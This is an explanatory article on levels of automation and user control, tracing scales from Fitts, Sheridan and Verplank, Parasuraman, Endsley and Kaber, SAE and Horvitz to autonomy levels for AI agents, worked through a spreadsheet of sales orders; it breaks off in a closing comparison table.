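# Levels of automation in AI assistance and their effect on user control

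## What it means to automate part of a task and stay in control

A level of automation is a position on a scale from fully manual to fully automatic work. Each position specifies what the machine does and what the person decides. Engineers drew up such scales from the 1970s on for undersea robots, cockpits and control rooms, and researchers have since written similar ones for AI assistants in spreadsheets, design tools and code editors. Much of the interest in these scales comes from concern about user control. A user who hands over more of a job has less to do, but may find it harder to direct the work, follow it, or correct it when it goes wrong.

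Automation has a fairly settled definition. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, two researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines), defined it as a machine performing a function that a person previously performed. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) opens with that definition, and *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors standard, uses a close variant. A definition from 2000, quoted in the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025), is usefully broader. It includes functions that a person never performed but conceivably could, and the machine may perform them "partially or fully".

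Automation is usually partial. Power steering adds force to a movement that the driver still makes. An automatic gearbox changes gear and leaves the rest of the driving to the driver. A spell checker finds possible misspellings, and the writer decides what to do about them.

A user with a sheet of orders wants to highlight every quantity over 40 in column C and chart the five best-selling products. Khurana, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me*, gave people two tasks much like these in Google Sheets and wrote down the correct steps. To highlight the quantities, the user selects cells C2 to C13, opens conditional formatting, which colours cells that meet a rule, and sets the rule to "greater than" 40. To make the chart, she sorts the whole table so that the top sellers are in the first rows, then creates a bar chart from those rows. A machine could do any or all of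 these steps, or it could propose a step and wait for her to accept it.

### Who does which part

Human factors researchers call the division of such steps between person and machine function allocation. The best-known attempt to say in general how to divide them is what later writers call the Fitts list. Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, led a group of ten psychologists who planned research for American air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better.

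| People did better | Machines did better |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then wiping it |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
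| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a general principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Some entries were based on measurements. Disoriented pilots took about a second and a half after a blindfold was removed to start levelling the aircraft by their instruments, and an autopilot would have responded much sooner. Other entries were based on everyday observation, such as that people easily recognise their own car from any angle, however dusty it is. The group admitted that parts of its case were little better than informed opinion.

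By this list, the machine should do most of the spreadsheet job, since comparing each quantity with 40 is routine work and sorting is a kind of calculation. Judgement is needed earlier, to choose 40 as the threshold and to decide whether "best-selling" means the most units or the most money. A single short request can therefore contain functions from both columns, so a designer needs to consider whether to automate each function separately, rather than the task as a whole.

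The list has had many critics, including Fitts himself, who called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962. De Winter and Dodou (2011) collected the objections in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. One objection is that the list ignores whether a person can bear to do the leftover job. Another is that it assigns each function permanently, although person and machine might sensibly take turns. Dekker and Woods rejected the whole exercise because they believed people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare. In their view, giving a function to a computer changes the person's work and creates new human weaknesses, often unexpected ones. De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defended the list as a description of what designers actually do, which is to automate a function once a machine clearly outperforms people at it.

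That description seems right, but it gives less guidance for AI assistants because the list of things humans do better has shrunk so much. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine would try only as many kinds of solution as its designer had planned for. By 2011, de Winter and Dodou could already point to machine learning as a form of inductive reasoning, and to computers that beat people at recognising faces under some conditions. A language model now takes a request in ordinary words and improvises a way of meeting it. Fitts and colleagues had allowed for something like this, warning that nobody could foresee what later machines would do.

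The framework in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) sorts the work of generative AI by function rather than by whether people or machines do it better. The six functions are production, idea generation, assistance, editing, explanation and open-ended interaction. Two separate dimensions cover who has the authority to decide and whether somebody needs to audit the process or the output. This separation is useful because a machine may perform a step better than a person and still need a person to check it.

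### Chat windows, copilots and agents

A chat window is the simplest way to use a language model. The owner of the orders sheet could describe her problem and get instructions to carry out herself. A copilot works inside the application. Khurana and colleagues use the word for language-model assistants that can automate software tasks in response to a request, and include Microsoft 365 Copilot among their examples. When she asks the copilot to highlight quantities over 40, it changes the colour of those cells, but she still directs the work request by request.

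An agent automates more of the task. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses the term for a system, powered by a language model, that can plan and take actions towards a goal over multiple iterations. The system repeatedly takes a step, reads the result and selects the next step. An agent asked to produce a monthly sales report might open the orders sheet, tidy the product names, sort the table, draw the chart, paste it into a document and email the document to a manager. Unlike a chat window, which returns text, an agent acts on files and services through software tools. It also carries on from one step to the next with little or no input from the user.

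Copilots and agents differ in their degree of autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) places both on one scale. Microsoft Copilot is at the low end, where the user does the high-level planning and the system acts only when the user calls on it. Devin, an agent that writes software, is much higher, at a level where the system involves the user only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs approval.

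Autonomy in this sense differs from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes autonomy as the degree to which an agent acts independently of its user, and capability as how well it performs on benchmarks, and notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. A designer can limit a very strong model to formatting one column each time the user clicks a button, or let a mediocre one run unattended all night. The level of automation is therefore partly a design choice, and a designer could lower it without making the model any worse.

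### Steering, understanding and correcting

Even if a machine can do every step of a task, there are reasons for the user to stay in control. The FAA gives two for a rule that the user must remain in command: the user is ultimately responsible for the task, and automation sometimes fails. Both apply to the orders sheet, since a manager who receives a wrong chart will take it up with the person who sent it. Dividing functions between the user and the machine does not by itself keep the user in command. Hornbæk and colleagues describe three common strategies for this division: automate everything possible, give each function to whoever does it best, or choose the cheapest split. They point out that none guarantees a human the final say.

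In the usual arrangement, the assistant works and the user checks. Fitts and colleagues recommended that machines monitor people instead, because they thought people were poor monitors who tended to become bored and inattentive during long quiet spells. Their own sponsors flagged this claim as debatable. Still, software that allows users to check the work doesn't ensure that they do, so whether they check is something to measure.

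User control consists of steering the work, understanding it and correcting it. In *Automation*, the engineer Thomas Sheridan describes the person who works with an automatic machine as a supervisor with six functions: planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Planning and programming steer the work, monitoring and diagnosing depend on understanding it, and intervening corrects it. Learning from experience informs all three the next time. The FAA has similar minimum requirements for the design of automated systems, which should keep users informed of their mode, intent, function and output, report their own failures, and allow manual override.

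Steering is the user's ability to direct the work, before it starts or while it is under way. Researchers look for it in edits and takeovers. One of the two assistants that Khurana and colleagues built showed the user what the model had extracted from her request and let her change it before the step ran. In the example, the user would see "column C" and "40" and could replace either. Research on driving concentrates on takeovers. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments that measured how quickly drivers took the wheel back from an automated car.

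Edit counts and takeover times need careful interpretation. A user may make many edits because they are firmly in control or because the assistant keeps misunderstanding the request, and a user who takes over quickly may still do so clumsily. It also helps to know whether each intervention brought the result closer to what the user wanted.

Understanding is harder to observe, so researchers ask questions. They usually test situation awareness, which means noticing the relevant facts about the task and the machine, understanding what they mean and anticipating what will happen next. In a simulator, an experimenter can freeze the scene and question the operator about it. For real settings, de Winter and colleagues list eye-tracking and questions during the work as alternatives. An experimenter testing the spreadsheet user could stop her and ask which cells the highlighting rule covers. To test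 whether she understands what the rule means, the experimenter could ask whether an order of exactly 40 should be coloured. It should not, since the rule is "greater than". To test anticipation, the experimenter could ask what will happen when a new order arrives in row 14. If the rule stops at C13, a new order for 60 units will stay plain, which a user could not know from merely looking at a correctly coloured sheet.

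Correcting means finding errors and repairing them, and it is best to count the two separately. This requires knowing how many errors there were, which depends on having an agreed right answer. Khurana and colleagues used their written-out steps as the right answer and scored each participant's work against them. They also checked the interaction logs for undone actions and repeated attempts. The logs are a good measure of effort, but they can't be used to identify errors the user never noticed, because she made no attempt to fix them.

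Feeling in control is different from being in control. After each task, Khurana and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with a statement that began "I felt I was in control". These ratings are useful because people may abandon a tool that makes them feel helpless, however accurate it is. But the ratings measure what users believe, and a user may believe that everything went to plan because she missed what went wrong. Sheridan urges researchers more generally to monitor what people do, in contrast to what they say they do or like.

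### When one ability survives without the others

Different failures with the orders sheet can damage different parts of control. In one failure that Khurana and colleagues illustrate, a copilot asked to colour the quantities over 40 colours the entire sheet. The mistake is obvious, and the user removes the colour by pressing undo. She may still not know why it happened, and if her next three requests produce the same result, she cannot steer the assistant, even though she can correct its work.

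The chart can also be wrong in a way that is harder to notice. Suppose the assistant draws it from the first five rows without sorting the table. The user gets a tidy bar chart of the five products that happened to be at the top of the sheet. It has the right number of bars and plausible sales figures, and nothing on the screen marks it as wrong. She could undo it with one keystroke, but she has no reason to. If control is measured by the features available to her, she has full power to correct the chart, and she might well agree that she felt in control, even though she found no errors.

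A user may understand what an agent did wrong and still be unable to undo it. If the agent has already emailed a chart to her manager, she may open the sheet, see that the data was never sorted, and know which step to redo. She can send an apology and a better chart, but she can't remove the first one from the manager's inbox. A user can also direct the work confidently while understanding little of it, as when she chooses the colours, title and bar style for a chart of the wrong five products.

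The quiet error is probably the most troublesome of these cases for designers, because an undo button doesn't help until somebody notices the error, and noticing depends on knowing roughly what the right result would look like. Fitts and colleagues made the same argument about air traffic controllers in 1951, writing that a controller could not take over sensibly in an emergency without an adequate picture of the traffic at that moment and for a short time before it. Later researchers used the term "out-of-the-loop problem" for the difficulty of stepping back in after a machine has been doing the work. The spreadsheet user faces a milder version of this problem because she has time to work out what happened, provided that something prompts her to look.

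## The ten-level scale and the four-stage model

How hard it is for a user to take back control depends partly on how much of the decision the machine took over. Most writers trace the idea of grading this to Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a technical report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) about underwater robots. Its ten-level scale is still the usual starting point, although its original purpose was much narrower than its later uses.

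### A scale for undersea robots

A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, and often a mechanical arm, that a person controls from a distance. Sheridan and Verplank reviewed what engineers then knew about using such machines to search underwater, recover objects and handle equipment. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and going deeper meant serious risk and expensive support. Teleoperators could replace divers, but the machines' arms were clumsier than human hands, murky water hampered their sensors, and signals arrived late. Many jobs also differed each time, so a machine that repeated one fixed routine was little help.

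A fully autonomous robot would have avoided the awkward remote control, but nobody knew how to build one. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) describes the two alternatives that Sheridan and Verplank suggested. Levels of automation would give designers some of the benefits of autonomy without requiring a fully autonomous machine. Supervisory control would let a person hand tasks to one or more machines and then monitor them.

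T. L. Brooks, a student in the same MIT laboratory, was developing a system of this second kind. Its operator could program a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. Resistance above a set level meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm turned it again. The operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick.

This example contains at least two decisions. The computer decides, without asking anyone, whether to give the nut another half turn, while the person decides whether the nut should come off at all. The arm's level of automation therefore depends on which decision is meant. Sheridan and Verplank did specify this. As Johnson and colleagues point out, the title of the original table limited it to "a single elemental decisive step".

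That table was three pages long and had one column for the person and another for the computer. It divided a decision into six functions: requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person what happened. Arrows between the columns showed which functions had to come before others. Most people now know only a condensed list that describes the computer's side.

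### The ten levels

The condensed list comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). To see what the levels mean for a user, suppose rows 6 and 9 of the orders sheet look like the same order entered twice. Someone has to decide what to do about this before anyone counts the best-selling products.

| Level | What the computer does | On the orders sheet |
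|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The user notices the pair and works out what to do |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | It lists every remedy: keep both rows, delete either, merge them, or mark them for checking |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | It lists two: delete row 9 or mark it for checking |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends deleting row 9, and leaves the deleting to her |
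| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It deletes row 9 once she clicks "accept" |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It deletes row 9 after ten seconds unless she stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It deletes row 9 and then displays a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It deletes row 9 and reports this only if she asks what changed |
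| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It deletes row 9 and displays a message only if its own rules call for one |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | It deletes row 9 or keeps it, whatever she wants |

At level 2 the machine starts to propose options, so the user no longer makes the first suggestion. This reduces her control only a little, because the list is complete and she can still choose freely. The loss is more serious at level 3, where the machine offers only a shortlist. If the best remedy is to phone the customer and the shortlist doesn't include it, she may never think of it. At level 4 the machine makes a single proposal, and she would have to come up with any alternative herself.

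Through level 5, row 9 stays until she acts. At level 4 she deletes it herself, and at level 5 the machine deletes it once she approves. At level 6 the machine deletes it unless she vetoes the deletion in time, so the row disappears if she is away from her desk. The 1978 wording for this level had the computer inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the 2000 list has only "a restricted time to veto". The newer wording fits a delay of ten seconds or a delay of a day, which would give her very different chances of stopping a mistake.

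The user loses guaranteed notice in two steps, at levels 8 and 9. At level 7 she can no longer prevent the deletion, but she is always notified and can restore the row. At level 8 she gets an answer only if she asks, so she needs some reason to be suspicious. At level 9 she may not get an answer even if she asks. These last few levels matter most for quiet errors, such as the chart of the wrong five products, because a user who isn't notified of a change has to find it by looking at the result.

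The levels are ranked, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Moving from level 2 to level 3 shortens the list of options, while moving from level 5 to level 6 lets the computer act without the user's approval. Sheridan himself later remarked, in a comment that Johnson and colleagues quote, that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

The scale also covers little of what happens before anyone considers options. An assistant might hide cancelled orders when the user opens the sheet and then offer no advice. It would be at level 1 for the decision about rows 6 and 9, because it gives no help with that decision. But it would already have determined which orders she sees, and perhaps which products she thinks are selling best.

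### Four stages, each with its own level

Parasuraman and colleagues dealt with this by dividing a task into four stages. Each stage can have any level from fully manual to fully automatic:

- **Information acquisition** is gathering the relevant facts, such as finding the product and quantity columns and leaving out cancelled orders.
- **Information analysis** is working out what those facts mean, such as adding up the units sold and ranking the products.
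- **Decision and action selection** is choosing what to do, such as whether to chart units or money, and with which kind of chart.
- **Action implementation** is doing it, such as sorting the rows and drawing the bars.

The ten-level list fits the third stage best, though its later levels extend into the fourth. The first two stages need their own levels. For acquisition, a low level might highlight the cancelled orders and a high level might hide them. The user can notice an order that the machine has wrongly classified as cancelled if it is highlighted, but not if it is hidden.

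The level of automation can differ widely between stages of the same system. A hospital might have software that reads a patient's test results and produces a diagnosis without help, while a doctor chooses the treatment unaided and a pump then delivers the drug automatically. A single number for the whole system would be misleading, since the doctor has complete control over the choice of treatment and very little over the diagnosis.

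The model was meant mainly to help designers decide what to automate and how far. The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage, then evaluates how those levels would affect the user's performance. Parasuraman and colleagues concentrated on four effects: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking a reliable machine less than the task requires) and loss of skill. If the effects look bad, the designer changes the levels and evaluates again. Once the effects look acceptable, the designer applies secondary criteria, chiefly how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be.

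Suppose the proposal is to delete duplicate orders at level 7. This would save the user some tedious work, but she would know less about her own data, and after a few weeks of correct deletions she would probably stop reading the messages. The designer might therefore lower the proposal to level 5. The designer would then need to know how often the assistant mistakes a genuine repeat order for a duplicate, and what a mistake would do. A wrong deletion is a nuisance if the sheet only feeds an internal chart, but if it feeds the invoices, the company doesn't get paid for an order it shipped.

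Putting human performance first differs from the practice that de Winter and Dodou described, in which the machine's abilities come first. Like Dekker and Woods, Parasuraman and colleagues held that automation changes people's work, and they pointed in particular to the new coordination it can require. A machine that spots duplicates better than the user does could therefore still make the two perform worse together. The procedure doesn't specify how to weigh one effect against another. If level 7 cuts workload a lot and situation awareness a little, two careful designers could reach opposite conclusions.

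Air traffic control was the paper's main worked example. Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart, and a conflict arises when two aircraft are on course to pass too close. Software can collect the positions, predict the conflict, propose a new heading for one aircraft, and send the instruction. Parasuraman and colleagues recommended high levels of automation for the first two of these stages, provided the system proved reliable. They recommended high levels for decisions only when little was at risk. Otherwise, the computer should at most suggest a preferred option, which is level 4 on the list.

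They added that if designers heavily automated risky decisions anyway, carrying out the action should stay partly manual, so that the controller has a last chance to catch an error before it reaches an aircraft.

The division is sensible if controllers can recognise a bad prediction. A controller who can't will still have full authority, but will choose a heading to avoid a conflict that doesn't exist or do nothing about a real one. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on its condition about reliability.

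### Generating options and choosing between them

A year earlier, the human factors researchers Mica Endsley and David Kaber had published another four-part scheme in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). It assigned each of four functions to the person, the computer or both. The functions are monitoring displays to see the state of the system, generating options or strategies, selecting one, and implementing it.

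Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, objected to the habit of giving the computer every task it could handle and leaving the operator the rest. They wanted intermediate levels that kept people involved by giving them some active part of the work. Their ten levels, with P for person, C for computer and P+C for both, are as follows.

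| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | P | P | P | P |
| 2. Action support | P+C | P | P | P+C |
| 3. Batch processing | P+C | P | P | C |
| 4. Shared control | P+C | P+C | P | P+C |
| 5. Decision support | P+C | P+C | P | C |
| 6. Blended decision making | P+C | P+C | P+C | C |
| 7. Rigid system | P+C | C | P | C |
| 8. Automated decision making | P+C | P+C | C | C |
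| 9. Supervisory control | P+C | C | C | C |
| 10. Full automation | C | C | C | C |

In the Endsley-Kaber scheme, a user who writes out a list of steps for the orders sheet and has the computer run them is at level 3, batch processing. At level 7, the rigid system, the computer produces a menu and she can only pick from it, so she still makes the final choice but can't add options of her own. The four-stage model doesn't capture this difference because it treats producing options and choosing between them as one stage. The Endsley-Kaber scheme, however, doesn't separate analysis from the other functions, which makes it harder to classify an error such as the computer ranking the products wrongly.

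Kaber and Endsley intended the scheme for manufacturing, remote control of robots, air traffic control and piloting, where operators have little time to handle several goals and competing tasks. Office work is often slower, which probably makes it easier for a user to take part in every function without being overloaded.

*Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation*, a Mississippi State University project for NASA, tested whether the scheme could classify a real machine. Researchers working with Endsley's company studied the MD-11, a large airliner with a highly automated cockpit for its time. They read the pilots' manuals, consulted experienced pilots and sorted every flight control function into the scheme's four categories. Then they worked out who performed each function in each automatic mode. The modes generally had low autonomy and often helped only with implementing. The aircraft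 had no expert system that could write and compare flight plans, so the researchers had to assume one to represent the higher levels in a simulator.

This is because the pilots had planned the route, even though the aircraft could follow it by itself once it was programmed. An autopilot can do nearly all of the physical flying and still leave the generating and selecting to people. A copilot that formats cells on request is similar, whereas an agent that decides how to produce a sales report takes on functions in the middle columns of the table.

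### Levels for driving

The best-known levels of automation today are those for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by the roles of the driver and the system. It comes from SAE International, a professional association that publishes engineering standards for vehicles.

At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A level 1 feature either steers or controls speed. A level 2 feature does both while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system does all the driving under the conditions its designers specified, so the person needn't supervise but must be ready to take over on request. At level 4 the system also handles its own failures, for instance by bringing the car to a safe stop. Level 5 removes the restriction to particular conditions, so the system can drive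 wherever a typical human driver reasonably could.

The main boundaries for user control are between levels 2 and 3, where the duty to supervise ends, and between levels 3 and 4, where the duty to take over ends. A less familiar change at level 4 is that the system may delay disengaging when the user asks it to, whereas features at levels 1 to 3 disengage immediately. Users of level 4 and 5 systems therefore cannot always switch them off at once while the car is moving.

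A system's level depends on how it is designed to be used, even if people use it differently. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it. Similarly, an assistant that waits for approval is at level 5 of the ten-level scale even if the user approves everything without reading it.

A higher driving level doesn't imply a more capable machine either. Airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades on closed tracks with no obstacles. A level 3 system for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International acknowledges that its levels combine two separate matters, the division of roles and the conditions of use, and recommends stating both for any feature at levels 1 to 4.

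These levels are now used well beyond engineering. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use them. They found that the levels influence which car people buy, and that there is a gap between what the levels explain and what people understand or need to know. Still, they concluded that it would be hard to propose a clearly better set.

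### Comparing two systems

Once a system has a separate level for each stage, it's less obvious what "more automated" means. Researchers use the term degree of automation for a ranking that takes levels and stages together. To define it, write each system as a profile of four numbers:

A = (a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄)

Here a₁ is the level of automation for acquiring information, a₂ for analysing it, a₃ for selecting an action and a₄ for implementing it. A second system, B, has the profile (b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄), measured on the same levels. B is more automated than A if bᵢ ≥ aᵢ at every stage and bᵢ > aᵢ at one or more stages. If each system is higher than the other at some stage, the rule doesn't rank them, so it gives only a partial order.

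As an example, two versions of an assistant chart the five best-selling products, and each stage of the work is scored from 0 to 3. At 0 the user does the whole stage, at 1 the machine does part of it, at 2 the machine does all of it but needs the user's approval, and at 3 the machine does all of it without approval.

Version A reads the sheet by itself. It ranks the products and shows her the ranking to approve. It then offers a few kinds of chart for her to choose from, and draws the chart when she presses a button. Its profile is (3, 2, 1, 2). Version B reads the sheet, ranks the products, chooses a chart and draws it, all without asking, so its profile is (3, 3, 3, 3). B is more automated because it matches A at the first stage and is higher at the other three.

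Versions C and D are narrower tools. Version C (3, 3, 0, 0) reads the sheet and ranks the products without asking, and she then chooses and draws the chart. With version D (0, 0, 3, 3), she finds the figures and ranks the products herself, and the tool chooses and draws a suitable chart. Neither is more automated than the other, because C is higher at the first two stages and D is higher at the last two.

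We can't compare the overall automation of C and D by adding up their levels, because each level is only a rank within one stage. Both totals are 6, but this would mean C and D are equally automated only if a 3 for reading a sheet represented as much automation as a 3 for drawing a chart, and nobody has measured that. A designer could also relabel the top level of the fourth stage as 10 without changing the order within that stage, and D would then have the larger total.

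Researchers who compare experiments often add the postulate that automating a later stage counts as more automation. On that view D is more automated than C, since D chooses and acts while C only informs. The postulate has some intuitive appeal, because a machine that only supplies information leaves the person to decide whether to act on it. But it goes beyond the rule above, which never compares levels at different stages. In many real systems the postulate makes no difference. Designers who automate a later stage have usually automated the earlier ones too, and then the rule alone is enough to rank the systems.

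Even with the postulate, some pairs can't be ranked. Suppose version D instead only helped her choose a chart and draw part of it, giving it levels of (0, 0, 1, 1). It would work at later stages than C but at lower levels, and there is no agreed way to weigh stage against level.

The same rule can show whether the Endsley-Kaber levels are in a proper order. Each function scores 0 if the person performs it, 1 if both do, and 2 if the computer does. Of the 45 possible pairs of levels, the rule ranks 42 in the order of their numbers. The exceptions are 3 and 4, 6 and 7, and 7 and 8. Batch processing (level 3) gives all of the implementing to the computer but none of the generating, whereas shared control (level 4) divides both between person and computer. If people in an experiment did worse at level 4 than at level 3, the experimenter would learn about those two ways of dividing the work but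 could not attribute the difference to a higher degree of automation.

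## Levels written for generative assistants and agents

The ten-level scale and the four-stage model suit machines whose designers know in advance what the machine will decide. The designer of an air traffic tool knows that it will predict conflicts and propose headings, and can set a level for each. A generative assistant takes open-ended requests in ordinary language, so its designer doesn't know whether the next one will be to sort a column or to explain why sales fell in March.

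A single response can also cover all four stages. If the owner of the orders sheet types "chart our five best-selling products", the assistant finds the columns, totals the units, picks a type of chart and draws it. She sees only the chart and has no chance to step in between the analysis and the action. If she types "sort the table by column C, largest first, and draw a bar chart of the top five rows", she makes those choices herself and leaves only the last stage to the assistant. The level of automation therefore depends on how she phrases the request, and she may not realise that she is choosing it.

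### From producing to evaluating

When an assistant produces the work, the user's role is to say what she wants and judge the result. *Agentic Software* (2026) describes this as a move from "doing" to "specifying what to do and verifying what was done". *Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2024) calls it the production-to-evaluation shift and compares it with the arrival of automation in cockpits and control rooms, where operators went from controlling a process by hand to supervising a machine that controlled it. The title echoes a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more important its human operator may be.

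The reviewed user studies show why evaluating suggestions can be hard work. In one, programmers used either GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, or ordinary autocomplete. The Copilot users more often failed to finish their tasks, and those who did finish were no faster, apparently because checking the suggested code took so long. Programmers in other studies compared checking code to proofreading, or complained that they couldn't guess where a bug might be in code they hadn't written. Long suggestions were harder to check, and some people coped by skimming for the keywords they expected to see.

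Those studies tested early tools, so their completion rates are weak evidence about current ones. The difficulty of checking has probably changed less. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the user still has to find the remaining ones in work she didn't do.

The shift is also only partial, since writing a good request is a kind of production. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users rated as experts in their task set off about 12 actions with each prompt, compared with about five for novices, which suggests that people who understand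 a problem well can hand over more of it at a time. The percentages are rough because a language model read the transcripts and attributed each decision. They also measure specifying much better than evaluating, because a user can make most of the plans and then accept the result without reading it.

Sellen and Horvitz (2023), in *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, drew on aviation to work out what could go wrong. They liked the word "co-pilot" because a co-pilot works under the pilot's direction, and the pilot makes the critical decisions and takes final responsibility. But they took four warnings from the history of autopilots:

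- People are poor monitors, as Fitts and colleagues thought. In a classic study of watching for rare events, even highly motivated people struggled to keep their attention on the task for more than about half an hour.
- The out-of-the-loop problem can be dangerous. In 1985 the crew of China Airlines Flight 006 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure, and the disoriented pilot lost control in a 30,000-foot plunge.
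- Skills decline without practice, including the skills needed to take over.
- People tend to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of weighing other evidence. Researchers call this automation bias.

Office workers usually have more time to take over from the automation, but loss of skill and automation bias don't depend on time pressure and seem just as likely in office work.

### Act, ask or stay silent

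Horvitz was studying how people and software could share control long before language models were capable of much of this. His 1999 paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, covers systems in which either the person or the machine can start the next step. It gives a rule for when the machine should start it, and he demonstrated the rule with LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program.

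When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing. Horvitz proposed choosing the option with the highest expected value, given that the system might be wrong about what she wanted. The values below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are invented for illustration.

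| | She wants an appointment | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting if she does want the appointment, because she has to answer a question first. It is much better than acting if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she wants one, the expected values are:

- Act: 1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p
- Ask: 0.9 × p + 0.7 × (1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.2p
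- Do nothing: 0 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 − p

Suppose an email mentions lunch on Thursday, and LookOut puts p at 0.6. Acting is worth 0.6, asking 0.82 and doing nothing 0.4, so LookOut should ask. With these values, doing nothing is best when p is below 0.25, and acting is best when p is above 0.875.

The thresholds change with the situation. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is reading, so an unwanted action might be worth 0.4 instead of 0. LookOut should then act once the probability that the user wants the action passes 0.75. Users could enter their own values, set the two thresholds directly, or switch to a manual mode in which LookOut waited for a click.

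When deciding whether to draft an appointment, LookOut could therefore be at level 1 of the ten-level scale for one email, level 5 for another and level 7 for a third. With current assistants, the uncertainty is slightly different, because a user who types a request wants something done, but the request may not specify exactly what. If the same values apply, an assistant that assigns a 60% probability to "best-selling" meaning the most units sold should ask the user which meaning is intended.

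The rule depends on a good estimate of p, and an overconfident assistant will act when it should have asked. The rule also counts only outcomes that someone has assigned a value. If acting automatically leaves the user knowing less about her own data, the calculation omits that loss unless the designer includes it.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang of the University of Washington, is the fullest attempt to build a scale for agents around the user. Its five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which means working without the user's involvement, from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy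 and low agency.

To illustrate the levels, they kept the model, tools and request the same and varied only the user's role. The orders sheet works as an example too. Suppose its owner wants a chart of the five best-selling products emailed to her manager.

As an **operator**, she plans the job herself. She decides that "best-selling" means most units sold, then asks the agent to sort the table and make a bar chart. The agent may suggest a next step, but it does nothing until she asks it to act or approves its suggestion. She writes and sends the email.

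As a **collaborator**, she receives a draft plan and edits it directly. She notices that rows 6 and 9 look like the same order, decides to investigate them herself, and leaves the chart to the agent. They work in the sheet at the same time, and each can see the other's progress. If the agent starts charting the wrong rows, she can take over and finish the chart.

As a **consultant**, the user gives advice while the agent does most of the planning and work. The agent asks whether she means units or money, and shows her a draft. If she spots a cancelled order in the figures, she may not be able to remove it from the chart herself and has to ask the agent to do it, by commenting on the draft or sending a message. She can also pause the agent and have it redo a step.

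As an **approver**, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. Before it started, she said that emails need her approval. The agent chooses units, deletes row 9, draws the chart and writes the email, then asks whether to send it. Row 9 was a genuine repeat order, so deleting it would mislead her manager, but she would have to check the agent's earlier work to find the mistake.

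As an **observer**, she can read a log of the agent's activity and use an emergency off switch, but the agent will probably have sent the email by the time she reads that it deleted row 9.

The user can lose the ability to edit directly and take over when she moves from the collaborator level to the consultant level. This is the most important boundary on the scale for user control, because she then depends on the agent to carry out her corrections. If it misunderstands her comment about the cancelled order, she can only try to explain again. Feng and colleagues say that there "may be no mechanism" for taking over at the consultant level, so the loss is typical but not inevitable. A designer could let an agent do all the planning and still let the user drag the edges of the chart's data range. That agent would be hard to place because it would combine consultant-level planning with collaborator-level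 controls.

The five roles match the 1978 levels only in part.

| User's role | Controls the user keeps | Nearest 1978 levels | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the job, and starts or approves each action | 2 to 5 | The ten levels don't cover who plans the whole job |
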